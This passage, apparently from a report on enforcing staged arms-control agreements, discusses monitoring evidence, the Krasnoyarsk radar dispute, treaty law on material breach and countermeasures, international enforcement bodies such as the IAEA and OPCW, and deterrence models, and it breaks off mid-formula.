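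Two sources are independent here if an error by one makes an error by the other no more likely, whether B is honest or cheating. Sources often aren't independent. The satellite and the informant may both have seen the same dummies, or the informant may be repeating a rumour that began with the photograph. In the last row of the table, the second source repeats half of the first one's false alarms, which removes most of the protection it would otherwise add. If it repeats all of them, it adds no protection. Before treating two reports as independent, A should ask where each came from and whether the analyst reading the second already knew about the first.

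The lower detection rate of 64% is just enough to deter B in the example where monitoring has to catch 62.5% of attempts, but not in the one where it has to catch 75%. Repeated reviews help somewhat, because launchers hidden this year will probably still be hidden next year. Two reviews in a row would miss them only 13% of the time, unless B has put them in a tunnel that defeats every review for the same reason. The two rules can also work together, so that an alarm from either source could open an inquiry, but A would need alarms from both before it could withhold its next cut.

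The result also depends on how suspicious A already was. If A puts the prior chance of cheating at 50%, one alarm raises it to 94%. The same alarm raises a neutral state's estimate from 1% to only 14%. The two states can look at the same photograph, agree on how reliable the satellite is, and still disagree about whether B is cheating.

Refusing an inspection is weaker evidence of cheating than it looks. If a cheat would refuse 60% of the time and an honest party with secrets to protect would refuse 40% of the time, a refusal raises the estimated probability of cheating from 10% to only about 14%. American officials gave Iraq's refusals far more weight than that. Coe and Vaynman also describe the 2002 intelligence judgment on Iraq's weapons programmes as almost entirely presumption. Analysts were not troubled by the lack of direct evidence because Iraq was known to be good at hiding things.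 If no monitoring result can lower A's suspicion, A's monitoring cannot clear an honest party.

Coe and Vaynman's model leaves out false alarms. They say in a footnote that a modest rate would not change their results, but that a deal gets harder to sustain as the rate rises, because a state might be punished despite complying.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

In the 1980s the United States correctly accused the Soviet Union of breaching the ABM Treaty, but it took six years to get a remedy. The treaty limited defences against ballistic missiles so that neither superpower could protect its whole territory. It required large early-warning radars to stand on a country's edge and face outward, because a radar in the interior might guide interceptors. Such radars also take years to build, so building an illegal one would alert the other side early to a forbidden defence. Radars for tracking objects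 in space could go anywhere.

In July 1983 an American spy satellite detected a huge new radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It had been under construction for several years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. The site was more than 465 miles from the nearest border, and the radar looked out over 2,500 miles of Soviet territory. Moscow said it was for tracking objects in space.

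President Ronald Reagan's January 1984 report to Congress called the Krasnoyarsk radar "almost certainly" a violation (Reagan Library, 1984). The administration was less sure of some other charges. For example, it found a "likely" violation in Soviet nuclear tests but admitted that the evidence was ambiguous. In February 1985, it dropped the "almost" from its finding on Krasnoyarsk (Reagan Library, 1985). It also found the Soviet Union in compliance on two other matters, which makes its accusations somewhat easier to believe. Throughout, it said that the United States was continuing to carry out its own obligations.

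Outsiders read the evidence differently. According to Time's *A report on arms infractions*, an official advisory panel alleged "material breaches" of half of the 26 arms agreements the Soviet Union had joined. Pike and Rich (1984), writing for the Federation of American Scientists, thought the radar was an isolated problem that the two governments could settle by negotiation.

The Standing Consultative Commission made no progress on the American complaint about the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk. American delegates raised it at eight meetings, and the Soviet side accused the United States in turn of building illegal radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England. Evidence that anyone could examine came from outside the commission. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987) reported that in April 1987 Jane's Defence Weekly published a satellite photograph from a Swedish company that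 appeared to support the American claim.

That September, Moscow let a group of Democratic members of the House of Representatives visit the site. Asia Times reports that they concluded it was probably an early-warning radar, not one for directing a missile defence, and that it broke the letter of the treaty but not its spirit. This made the Soviet motive look less alarming but did not clear Moscow, because the treaty prohibited an early-warning radar at Krasnoyarsk. The Los Angeles Times (1987) quoted a State Department spokesman as saying that the finding stood and only dismantling the radar would resolve it. In October the Soviet Union announced a halt to construction.

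By the summer of 1988 nobody in Reagan's cabinet doubted the violation. His advisers met on 6 July to discuss whether to call it a material breach. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci argued that if Reagan didn't, no later president would. Attorney General Edwin Meese compared Moscow to a burglar, who has still committed a crime even if he climbs back out of the window. The State Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed using the term. Max Kampelman of the State Department said it would signal an intention to leave the treaty, which he believed nobody wanted to do. General Robert Herres, for the Joint Chiefs, said there could be no material breach until the radar was switched on.

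CIA director William Webster explained the Krasnoyarsk radar's location fairly innocently. It probably filled a gap in Soviet warning coverage, and the ground closer to the border was wasteland. He still thought the radar was a material breach. Michael Krepon's *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019) summarises a similar account that two former Soviet negotiators gave later. They said the military chose the site mainly to save money and used space tracking as a cover story.

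The government also had no good response ready, as national security adviser Colin Powell pointed out in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Powell)*. Reagan approved a plan not to declare a material breach before or during that summer's treaty review. In its *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988), the United States reserved the right to do so later and repeated that it would sign no START agreement while the radar stood. It also said that even a full construction freeze would neither correct the violation nor meet U.S. concerns about its impact. According to the State Department's minutes of the July meeting, most of Reagan's advisers thought that the part already built had used up some of the warning time. A later Pentagon study under Carlucci, in *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Carlucci to the President's Assistant*, examined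 other responses, including keeping old missile submarines in service and deploying more missiles. Every option had drawbacks, and in his covering memorandum Carlucci called the refusal to conclude START "a most fitting political response".

Moscow offered several partial remedies. It proposed turning the site into an international space centre, and its negotiator Viktor Karpov asked whether dismantling only the transmitter would be enough, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record*. The Americans insisted on dismantling the whole radar. In September 1989 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, promised to dismantle it unconditionally. On 23 October his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the station, "as big as an Egyptian pyramid", had openly violated the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty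 Violation* (1989). Dismantling had begun by May 1990, and the United States had never suspended any part of the treaty.

### Why Moscow gave up the radar

The dates only partly support the conclusion that the United States got the radar removed by finding the violation and withholding START. The American finding had little visible effect for four years, and by 1986 the radar looked complete from the outside, according to the Reagan Library (1987). Gorbachev came to power in 1985, and construction stopped two years later.

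After that, the Soviets kept asking for less in return for dismantling the radar. In November 1987, six senior officials still wanted to trade it for the American ones at Thule and Fylingdales, according to their memo of 21 November, *Considerations on issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*, published by the National Security Archive. As a last resort, they would dismantle the radar's equipment if both sides promised not to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* reported that Moscow made much the same offer publicly in July 1988, while still denying any violation. Fourteen months later, Moscow dropped its conditions.

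The radar dispute alone can't account for Moscow's decision to give up the radar. At the same September 1989 meetings, Moscow stopped insisting that START depend on a deal over missile defence, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Remove Major Obstacle to Arms Treaty*, and became more flexible on sea-launched cruise missiles. Gorbachev was changing his whole approach to Washington and might have given up the radar anyway. It was also an easy concession, because the CIA thought the damaged, unfinished radar needed three or four years of repairs, and Shevardnadze could imply that the military had misled the civilian leadership about its purpose.

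But American insistence, rather than a general wish for better relations, probably explains why Moscow demolished the whole station when it would have much preferred to keep the site for space research. Shevardnadze told parliament that dismantling would save the ABM Treaty, open the way to START and give Moscow the right to press its complaints about the American radars. He was defending the decision against critics at home, so he had reason to stress the gains. Still, his first argument worked only because the treaty was in force. If Washington had suspended it in 1988, Moscow would have had less reason to give up the radar. The threat to declare a material breach may also have helped, but the record doesn't show how much it mattered compared with withholding START.

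The United States could wait because the ABM Treaty did not require it to give up more weapons each year while the radar stood. A and B would have less time. They would have completed all five of their annual cuts in the time that passed between the satellite's discovery in July 1983 and Gorbachev's promise in September 1989.

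## Who may declare a breach in law and in practice

Reagan's advisers argued over the words "material breach" in July 1988 because a state that can establish a material breach may stop performing the treaty. The main rules are in the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*. The Convention sets out what a wronged state may do and in what order, but it provides no judge for most disputes.

### What a material breach allows

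Under Article 60, if B materially breaches a treaty with A, then A may "invoke the breach as a ground" for ending the treaty or suspending all or part of it. The International Law Commission chose this wording to make clear that A may argue for ending the treaty but can't simply declare it ended. The treaty stays in force until A acts on the breach.

Suppose instead that ten states have signed. If B commits a material breach, the other nine can suspend or end the treaty only if they all agree. A party acting alone can only suspend it. If the breach has "specially affected" that party, it may suspend the treaty between itself and B. This works for a treaty on diplomatic privileges, since a state can withhold them from B's diplomats and still grant them to everyone else's. It works badly for a treaty limiting launchers, because a state that keeps 100 launchers to guard against B could also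 use them against the other eight.

Article 60 also covers treaties in which one party's material breach "radically changes the position of every party". Any party except the violator may then suspend the treaty with respect to itself, and so towards everyone. Disarmament treaties are a standard example (Chatinakrob, 2018, *Material Breach and its Exception*). The rule protects states that comply, but it can also make the agreement collapse. B's hidden launchers would give nine states a reason to stop cutting, and each would decide for itself whether to stop.

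The limit on launchers is plainly essential to the treaty's purpose, so exceeding it by one launcher might be a material breach on the wording of Article 60 alone. Chatinakrob cites commentators who require a substantial violation, which would exclude a trivial excess. Inspection clauses can also be essential, because the Commission's commentary included ancillary provisions that a party regards as essential to carrying out the treaty. B could therefore commit a material breach by shutting inspectors out of an empty depot.

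A treaty's own provisions on breach take precedence over Article 60. Drafters can therefore list the provisions they consider essential and specify who may suspend which steps.

### Notice, waiting and lost rights

A state that wants to suspend a treaty has to follow Articles 65 to 67. A must notify B in writing of the measure it proposes and its reasons, then wait at least three months, "except in cases of special urgency". If B doesn't object, A may go ahead by sending a formal instrument. A can withdraw its notice at any time before it takes effect.

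If A's third cut is due on 1 January, A would normally have to give notice by 1 October. But B will object whether or not it has breached the agreement, and the two states must then seek a settlement by negotiation, mediation or other peaceful means. If they have not settled within 12 months of the objection, either can start conciliation, which ends in a non-binding report. A's fourth cut would fall due before the conciliators had reported. The Convention lets a party go straight to court only in disputes about a few fundamental norms.

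The natural reading is that A may not suspend while the two sides are seeking a settlement. Special urgency shortens the three-month wait, but Article 65 doesn't define the term, and the duty to seek a settlement still applies once B has objected. There is also a loophole that lets A miss its cut without giving notice, then give the notice in answer to B's complaint.

A state that waits too long can also lose the right to invoke a breach. Under Article 45, this happens if it knows the facts and either agrees that the treaty continues or behaves as if it had accepted this. The United States avoided that risk over Krasnoyarsk by reserving its right to declare a material breach. If A keeps cutting during the investigation of the 60 launchers, it should put a similar reservation in writing.

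During a suspension, Article 72 leaves the rest of the parties' legal relationship intact. It also bars acts that would obstruct a resumption, as the Commission had proposed. Keeping 100 launchers in service wouldn't obstruct a resumption, but demolishing the inspectors' monitoring posts would. Rushing to build 300 new launchers might, although A could answer that it suspended in order to be free to build. A drafter who wants to avoid that argument should list the forbidden acts.

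### Which rules bind the United States

The United States signed the Convention in 1970 but has never ratified it. The U.S. Senate's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which put the treaty before senators, described it as already "the authoritative guide to current treaty law and practice". Even so, a state outside the Convention has to follow only those of its rules that are also customary law, meaning rules that states generally observe because they consider them obligatory.

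Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties mostly reflects customary law. The International Court of Justice, the United Nations' court for disputes between states, said in 1971 that the rules on material breach codified existing custom "in many respects". It took the same view in *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), where the Convention did not apply directly because both states had ratified it after making their treaty.

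The case for treating the procedural articles as customary law is weaker. Chatinakrob treats Article 65 as custom, partly because a passage in the 1997 judgment describes such rules as at least generally reflecting customary law. But the Court was recording a point on which Hungary and Slovakia agreed. The legal scholar Duncan Hollis writes in Opinio Juris' *Is Violating “Serious Obligations” of the INF Treaty the same as its “Material Breach”?* that states largely ignore these steps in practice. The United States probably has to give notice and act in good faith, but it would be hard to hold it to exactly three months' notice or to the Convention's conciliation procedure.

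### Countermeasures as a quicker route

Instead of suspending the treaty, A can take a countermeasure under the law of state responsibility. A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act meant to bring B back into compliance. The 1997 judgment distinguished treaty law, which determines whether a treaty is in force, from the law of responsibility, which determines what a state owes for breaking it.

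| | Suspension under treaty law | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| What B must have done | Committed a material breach | Broken any obligation it owes A |
| A's own duty | Lapses during the suspension | Continues, but B's breach excuses A for not performing it |
| What A may withhold | Performance of the treaty that B broke | Performance of that treaty or another one |
| Main conditions | Notice, a waiting period and an attempt to settle any objection | A prior demand, proportionality, and a measure A can reverse |
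| When it ends | When the parties resume the treaty | When B complies |

The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility also require an accuser to give notice and offer to negotiate, but the accuser may first take urgent measures needed to protect its rights. Countermeasures may not involve force. Withholding the third cut fits these conditions fairly well, because A can scrap the same 100 launchers later.

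The choice also depends on what A wants. Suspension would free B as well, so it is a poor way to make B finish its cuts. Hollis thought that in 2014 the United States avoided the term "material breach" over Russia's missile because it wanted Russia to stay bound by the treaty.

### What courts have said about self-judging

Courts have let states act on a unilateral determination, but they have not treated it as final.

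The strongest support for letting states judge breaches for themselves comes from a dispute between France and the United States. In 1978 France objected when Pan Am wanted to move passengers to a smaller plane in London on its flights from the American West Coast to Paris. Pan Am flew anyway, French gendarmes intervened, and the United States ordered restrictions on French flights. In an award published by the United Nations, the arbitrators wrote that "each State establishes for itself its legal situation vis-à-vis other States", unless a treaty provides otherwise. A state that believes another has broken an obligation may therefore respond without waiting for a ruling.

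The arbitrators required a response to be roughly equivalent to the alleged breach, though they counted the principle at stake as well as the airlines' losses. They said it should also be "a wager on the wisdom, not on the weakness of the other Party". A state that responds before a tribunal exists must do everything it can to speed up the arbitration. Once a tribunal can act, a state loses the right to start countermeasures to the extent that the tribunal can protect the parties by interim orders.

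That last condition is useful to drafters because A would have much less legal basis for imposing a freeze itself if a standing panel could order one within days.

The arbitrators unanimously upheld the American response, and by two votes to one they agreed that Pan Am could change planes as long as the service was continuous. They assumed that France was in breach when they examined the response, so the award does not protect a state that accuses the wrong party. They decided the case about seven months after the gendarmes stepped in, fast enough to be useful between two annual cuts.

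A state that accuses another of breaching a treaty cannot use that accusation to avoid the body that would rule on it. In February 1971, after hijackers took an Indian airliner to Pakistan, India barred Pakistani aircraft from its airspace. Pakistan complained to the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which settles disputes under the main aviation treaties. India replied that the treaties were no longer operating between the two countries, partly because Pakistan had committed a material breach, so the Council had no authority.

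The International Court of Justice (1972) voted 14 to 2 to reject India's argument that the Council could not hear Pakistan's complaint because India had suspended the treaty. The judges reasoned that dispute clauses would be useless if a state could escape them merely by alleging that the treaty was suspended. Finding a material breach also requires interpreting the treaty to identify the essential provision, which was the Council's job. The Court did not decide whether India's suspension was valid. It took 17 months from Pakistan's complaint just to establish who could hear the case, and the Council never ruled on the merits.

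The principle has lasted. SCC Online reports that the Court relied on the 1972 judgment in a later dispute between Qatar and the neighbours that had closed their airspace to it.

The Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros case shows how both parties to a treaty can breach it. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a joint system of dams on the Danube. Hungary suspended its work in 1989 and then abandoned much of it. Czechoslovakia began building a substitute on its own territory in November 1991. On 19 May 1992 Hungary announced that the treaty would end six days later, and in October Czechoslovakia diverted the river.

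The International Court of Justice held that Hungary's notice in May was premature because Czechoslovakia had not yet broken the treaty. In the Court's view, the breach occurred only when Czechoslovakia diverted the water, not when it built the works that made the diversion possible. Hungary had also helped cause the situation by abandoning its own work, so its notice did not end the treaty.

In *Case concerning Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), the International Court of Justice also rejected Czechoslovakia's diversion of the shared river as a countermeasure. Czechoslovakia had a real grievance and had repeatedly asked Hungary to resume work, but it took 80 to 90 per cent of the river for its own use, which was out of proportion to the injury. The Court therefore did not need to decide whether the diversion was reversible. It found both states in breach and told them to carry out the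 treaty in the light of what had happened since 1989.

The ruling on premature notice matters for weapons that take years to build. General Herres had made a similar argument about the unfinished radar at Krasnoyarsk. If the treaty prohibits only the possession of more than 800 launchers, A may be unable to declare a breach while B builds a factory for another 200. A drafter can avoid this by prohibiting the factory's construction, so that the breach begins when B starts building.

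Greece lost *Application of the Interim Accord of 13 September 1995* (2011) at the International Court of Justice because its grievance was too minor to justify its conduct. In the 1995 accord, Greece had agreed not to object if its northern neighbour joined international organisations under the provisional name "the former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia", but in 2008 it opposed the country's admission to NATO. Greece argued that it could withhold performance because its neighbour had not performed, that it was responding to material breaches, and that it was taking a countermeasure.

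The judges rejected all three defences. Judge Bruno Simma (2011), in *Application of Interim Accord*, summarised them as finding only "one single, isolated instance" of a breach by the other side. It had used a prohibited symbol but stopped after Greece complained, and the breach was not material. Greece also could not show that its stand on NATO in 2008 was a response to an incident four years earlier. A state that saves up old violations for when it wants to leave may therefore find them of little use in court.

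### What a mistaken accuser risks

An honest mistake is no defence. If A withholds its third cut and B turns out to have complied, A's missed cut is itself a breach, for which A may owe reparation. If the breach is serious, B may suspend the agreement, as A wrongly thought it could. The Commission's commentary to its 2001 articles states that a state taking countermeasures on its own assessment does so at its own risk.

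This risk is mostly theoretical in arms control. Few such treaties send disputes to a court, and among the Security Council's five permanent members only Britain accepts the International Court's general jurisdiction, with exceptions. A is more likely to suffer from B's reaction and from other governments' reluctance to believe its next claim. If the agreement has no body that can clear B, A might avoid even these consequences, because its accusation would never be disproved.

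### Councils and boards that decide instead

Since the start of the nuclear age, governments have tried to take the decision about whether a breach has occurred away from the accuser. In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission that an international authority control dangerous atomic activities everywhere. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once the system was working. The Security Council would punish violators, and its permanent members would have, in Baruch's words, "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements."

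The Soviet Union wanted states to ban and destroy the bombs first, and it insisted on keeping the veto. It had few allies on the Security Council and could expect to lose most votes. In December the Atomic Energy Commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan stalled in the Security Council. Dean Acheson, who had led the study behind the American plan, thought its language on punishment added nothing and would almost certainly prevent Soviet acceptance. Removing the veto would have prevented deadlock, but punishing a great power would still have been dangerous, and the proposal gave the state most likely to be outvoted a strong reason not to join.

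Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that states are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. The agency's Board of Governors, made up of 35 states, decides whether a state is in non-compliance by a simple majority of those voting. The Board then reports the case to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action.

The Board has used its discretion. In 2004 South Korea disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium. The Board expressed serious concern but did not find the country non-compliant. In September 2005 it found Iran non-compliant, by 22 votes to 1 with 12 abstentions, for breaches the Agency had described almost two years earlier. The cases differed, since Iran had hidden a much larger programme for 18 years and South Korea had come forward. But the Board also delayed over Iran because European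 governments were negotiating with it. A political body can use the timing of a finding as a bargaining tool, which helps diplomacy but makes the finding less useful as a trigger for the next step.

The Board also has no control over what others do with its findings. In 2011 it found, by 17 votes to 6 with 11 abstentions, that Syria had broken its obligations by secretly building what was very likely a nuclear reactor, and the Security Council took no action. In June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions, and Israel attacked Iran the next day. The vote didn't cause the attack, which Israel had prepared well beforehand.

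The Chemical Weapons Convention divides enforcement among three bodies. The Technical Secretariat inspects and reports, the 41-member Executive Council can demand that a state correct a problem, and the Conference can suspend that state's rights. A challenge inspection requested by a member goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council votes within 12 hours to stop it. No member has made such a request, perhaps because governments fear retaliation or the embarrassment of finding nothing.

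The Syrian case tested the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules on the consequences of a breach. A joint mission of the United Nations and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons had blamed the Syrian government for several chemical attacks, but Russia vetoed the renewal of the mission's mandate in late 2017. In June 2018 the Convention's members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation's Technical Secretariat identify attackers. Its investigators reported in April 2020 that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine around the town of Ltamenah in March 2017.

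The Executive Council then gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities involved, but Syria did not. On 21 April 2021 the Conference voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's rights to vote, to stand for the Executive Council and to hold office. Russia voted against but had no veto, and abstentions did not count towards the two-thirds majority.

Syria lost privileges but kept all its duties, and no other state gained permission to make chemical weapons. This is a good model for a staged agreement because the sanction falls on the violator and leaves the limits in place. But the vote to impose it came four years after the attacks, and losing voting rights in The Hague was a minor penalty for a government fighting a civil war.

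### Iraq and Resolution 1441

The dispute over Iraq shows what can happen when a council finds a breach but does not make clear who may find the next one.

In Resolution 678 of November 1990, the Security Council authorised states helping Kuwait to use "all necessary means" to drive out Iraq's army and restore peace in the area. After the war, Resolution 687 of April 1991 set the terms of a ceasefire. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear weapons programme and its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, under international inspection. The Council found Iraq in material breach of these terms as early as August 1991. When American, British and French aircraft struck Iraq in January 1993, after another such finding, the UN Secretary-General said they had a mandate under Resolution 678.

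On 8 November 2002 the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441. The Council decided that Iraq "has been and remains in material breach" and gave Iraq a final opportunity to comply. False statements in Iraq's new weapons declaration, together with a failure to cooperate, would be a further material breach. This would be reported to the Council "for assessment", and the Council would then meet to "consider the situation". The Council also recalled that it had warned Iraq of "serious consequences".

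The American ambassador, John Negroponte, told the Council that the resolution contained no "hidden triggers" and no "automaticity" for the use of force. He added that it did not stop any state from enforcing earlier resolutions if the Council failed to act. France, Russia and China, which had also voted for the resolution, declared that only the Council could decide how to respond to a further breach.

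The United States argued that a ceasefire depends on compliance with its terms. On this argument, Iraq's violations revived the authority to use force in Resolution 678, just as a serious violation of an armistice had traditionally allowed the other side to resume fighting. Resolution 687 described the ceasefire as one between Iraq, Kuwait and the states cooperating with Kuwait, so those states could claim to be the wronged parties. The United States also held that whether Iraq had committed a further breach was an objective fact that each state could assess. The wording of Resolution 1441 also supported the American position, because the Council had undertaken only to "consider" a further breach, not to decide anything. France and Russia had wanted a second decision, but the resolution did not explicitly require one.

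Opponents replied that Resolution 678 was about liberating Kuwait and did not give individual states a permanent licence to attack Iraq. The Security Council had set the ceasefire terms, and in Resolution 687 it reserved any further steps for itself. "Assessment" by the Council would be an empty formality if one member could do it alone. Opponents also rejected the comparison with treaty law, because a material breach lets a wronged state stop performing its own duties under the treaty but does not give it a right to use force.

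Britain's Attorney General, Peter Goldsmith, wrote in confidential advice on 7 March 2003 that a second Security Council resolution would be the safest course. He thought there was a reasonable case that the earlier authority to use force against Iraq could revive without one, but that a court might well disagree. He knew of no other state that shared the American view that individual states could assess the breach. His office then asked for confirmation that Iraq had committed further material breaches, and was told that this was unequivocally Prime Minister Tony Blair's view. On 17 March Goldsmith told Parliament that the authority had revived. The British position therefore also came to depend on one government's finding of a breach.

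Britain, the United States and Spain sought a resolution declaring that Iraq had missed its final opportunity, but withdrew the draft on 17 March for lack of support. The invasion began three days later.

The opponents had the better legal case. The American reading justified war by the resolution's silence on whether a second Council decision was needed, but Negroponte had helped win votes for that text by assuring members that it would not automatically trigger the use of force. A Dutch government inquiry concluded in 2010 that Resolution 1441 could not reasonably be read as authorising individual states to use force. Britain's Iraq Inquiry did not rule on the war's legality, but in 2016 it called the way ministers had settled the legal basis "far from satisfactory".

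The term "material breach" had covered two charges against Iraq that differed in gravity. In February 2003 inspectors established that Iraq's al-Samoud 2 missile exceeded the 150-kilometre limit, a real violation that Iraq had begun to correct before the invasion by destroying the missiles under supervision. The much graver charge, that Iraq held stockpiles of chemical and biological weapons, was false, as the American-led Iraq Survey Group found after the war.

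To remedy this, A and B should specify separately in the agreement who may find a breach, who may find that B has failed to correct it, and what each finding permits. They should not include the phrase "serious consequences" unless they have agreed what those consequences are.

### Choosing who decides

No single decider is both quick and hard to abuse, so it makes sense to give different deciders different powers. For example, one party could start a 90-day hold alone, but only a council could extend it. The council's voting rule would determine who benefits from deadlock. Under the snapback in the Iran nuclear deal, a veto protected the accuser rather than the accused. Drafts of AI treaties that give such decisions to a council also have to choose whom deadlock should benefit.

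| Who decides | Speed | Exposure to a veto | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The accuser | Days | None | Acts on a false alarm, or invents a breach in order to leave |
| A joint commission of the parties | Weeks if the accused has an innocent explanation, years if it doesn't | Complete, since either side can refuse to agree | Talks continue without a finding while the alleged breach goes on |
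| A technical body | Weeks with good access, years without it | None over its conclusions, but the accused can deny access and governments can end its mandate | Reports that it cannot verify the facts, and each side reads this its own way |
| A political council | Days if the main powers agree, otherwise years | Depends on the voting rule: high in the Security Council, low where a majority or two-thirds is enough | Members vote with their allies, or agree on wording that each reads differently |

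## How to choose a response that fits the breach

A finding of breach has no consequences for B until somebody acts on it. The strategist Fred Iklé, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, complained in Foreign Affairs in January 1961 that governments were arguing about how to detect violations and neglecting what would come next. He wrote that good inspectors will not deter a state that expects to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" the reaction. *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”* (Roberts, 2001) quotes the passage at length.

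Iklé's RAND Corporation paper *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Ikle, 1960) distinguishes military measures that restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement from measures that go further. Iklé doubted that restoring the balance would deter anyone, because a cheat could think "heads you lose, tails we're even". Suppose A's monitoring finds 80% of hidden launchers, and A always responds by building enough to catch up. B then has a 20% chance of getting ahead and an 80% chance of ending up even, so it might as well try.

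To deter B, discovery has to leave it worse off than if it had complied. Undetected cheating is worth *G* to B, while discovery cancels that gain and leaves B worse off by a further *F*. If monitoring finds 80% of hidden launchers, B can't expect to gain from cheating when 0.8 × *F* is at least 0.2 × *G*, so the penalty *F* has to be at least a quarter of the gain. If monitoring finds only 20%, the penalty has to be at least four times the gain.

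Penalties also hurt the state that imposes them. Iklé thought a government that wanted to deter violations had to show that it would make a "double sacrifice", spending more on defence and risking a faster arms race. He expected the injured government to hesitate, because it might have other policies it cared about more, and he expected people around the world to forget the violation. Roberts adds that a coalition of many states is no more reliable, since states that a violation doesn't threaten have little reason to make sacrifices to punish it. B may therefore doubt a very large threat, and a smaller response that A would clearly carry out can deter B better.

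### From a protest to withdrawal

The table applies seven responses to the 60 launchers that A thinks B has hidden. Both sides have declared 800, and the third cut of 100 is due.

| Response | What A does | If B is innocent | If B is cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protest | Complains, and makes its cut | B loses almost nothing | B keeps its 60 |
| Demand for a cure | Gives B a deadline to explain or destroy the launchers | B can clear itself | B must give them up or face something worse |
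| Matching act | Scraps 40 launchers instead of 100 | A has 60 too many for a while | The two sides are level at 760 |
| Freeze | Stops at 800, as does B | Both keep 100 they should have scrapped | B stays 60 ahead |
| Partial suspension | Stops performing one part of the agreement | B loses the benefit of that part | The same, which may not bother B much |
| Release | Treats its launcher ceiling as no longer binding | B faces a build-up it did nothing to cause | A can outbuild B |
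| Withdrawal | Leaves the whole agreement after giving notice | B loses every benefit | B is free to arm openly |

A partial suspension can leave the weapons limits in force, as when the United States withheld New START data from Russia in 2023. A matching act fits the breach more exactly than the other responses, provided that A knows how many launchers B has hidden. But it only restores the balance, so by Iklé's reasoning it needs an added penalty.

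The four grades of non-compliance suggest which response to try first. A breakdown at the scrapyard calls for a new deadline, and a dispute over the meaning of "eliminate" calls for a meeting of the joint commission. If an official listed launchers at the wrong base by mistake, the other side should demand a correction. Deliberate concealment can justify a matching act or a freeze, followed by release from obligations if B won't give up the weapons.

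How sure A is matters as much as how serious the breach would be. If a release would do four times as much harm when B is innocent as it would prevent when B is guilty, A should be more than 80% sure of B's guilt before choosing it. One alarm in the earlier example left A only 64% sure, which is enough for a short freeze but not for a release.

### How long a suspension has to last

Game theorists have a simple way to estimate how much punishment deters cheating. Suppose each state gets a payoff of 3 a year if both keep to the limits and 1 if both race. A state that cheats while the other complies gets 5 that year. The discount factor, written δ, is the value today of one unit of payoff next year. A patient government might have a δ of 0.9. One that expects to lose power soon, or thinks the agreement is about to collapse anyway, might have a δ of 0.4.

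Cheating gives B a one-time gain of 2, because it gets 5 instead of 3. If A detects the cheating and both sides then race, B loses 2 in each year of the suspension, because it gets 1 instead of 3.

If the suspension is permanent, B's losses total 2δ + 2δ² + 2δ³ + … = 2δ ÷ (1 − δ), which is at least 2 when δ is at least 0.5. If the suspension lasts one year, B loses only 2δ, so the threat works only if δ is 1, meaning that B cares as much about next year as about this one, and even then B only breaks even. If it lasts three years, the threat works when δ + δ² + δ³ ≥ 1, which holds from about δ = 0.54.

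The threat of a three-year suspension deters nearly as many governments as the threat of a permanent one, because a government that heavily discounts the future gives little weight to the years after the third.

With smaller steps, much shorter suspensions can deter cheating. If the payoff from cheating alone falls from 5 to 3.5 and the other payoffs stay fixed, B gains only 0.5 by cheating. A one-year suspension then deters B if 2δ ≥ 0.5, which means δ must be at least 0.25.

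That result depends heavily on keeping the other payoffs fixed. Suppose smaller steps reduced the payoff from mutual restraint to 1.5 and the payoff from cheating alone to 2. B would still gain 0.5 by cheating but would lose only 0.5 from a year's suspension, so the required δ would return to 1. A suspension has to put at risk more than the one small step that B cheated on. A release does this because the parties lose the restraint they have already built up. A freeze withholds only the next cut, so it may have to last longer to deter equally well.

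The calculation also assumes that B's advantage ends when the suspension begins. But hidden launchers stay useful until they are destroyed, so the suspension should last until there is proof that they are gone, rather than for a fixed time.

### Punishing a party that may have complied

So far we have assumed that A knows whether B cheated. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) drops that assumption for cartels. In its model, each firm agrees to restrict its sales to keep the price up, but can see only the market price, not what the other firms sell. A low price may mean that a firm cheated or that customers bought less.

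The firms deal with this by fighting a price war whenever the price drops below a set level, then going back to restricting sales after a fixed time. The threat is enough to stop everyone from cheating, so in the model every price war follows a fall in demand, not cheating. The firms know this but still have to fight, because if they excused low prices, one of them would start to cheat. But the war has to end, because if it were permanent, a month of low demand would eventually destroy a cartel in which every member had kept its word.

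The same trade-off appears if A and B use the monitoring described earlier, which catches 80% of cheating and wrongly accuses an honest party in 5% of annual reviews. Suppose an alarm about either party suspends the agreement for both, and nobody investigates further. The chance of an alarm each year is 9.75% when both comply and 81% when one cheats. Cheating therefore raises the chance of suspension by about 71 percentage points, compared with 100 points under perfect monitoring.

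Write *q* for the 9.75%, *d* for the 81%, and *T* for the length of the suspension in years. A party complies if

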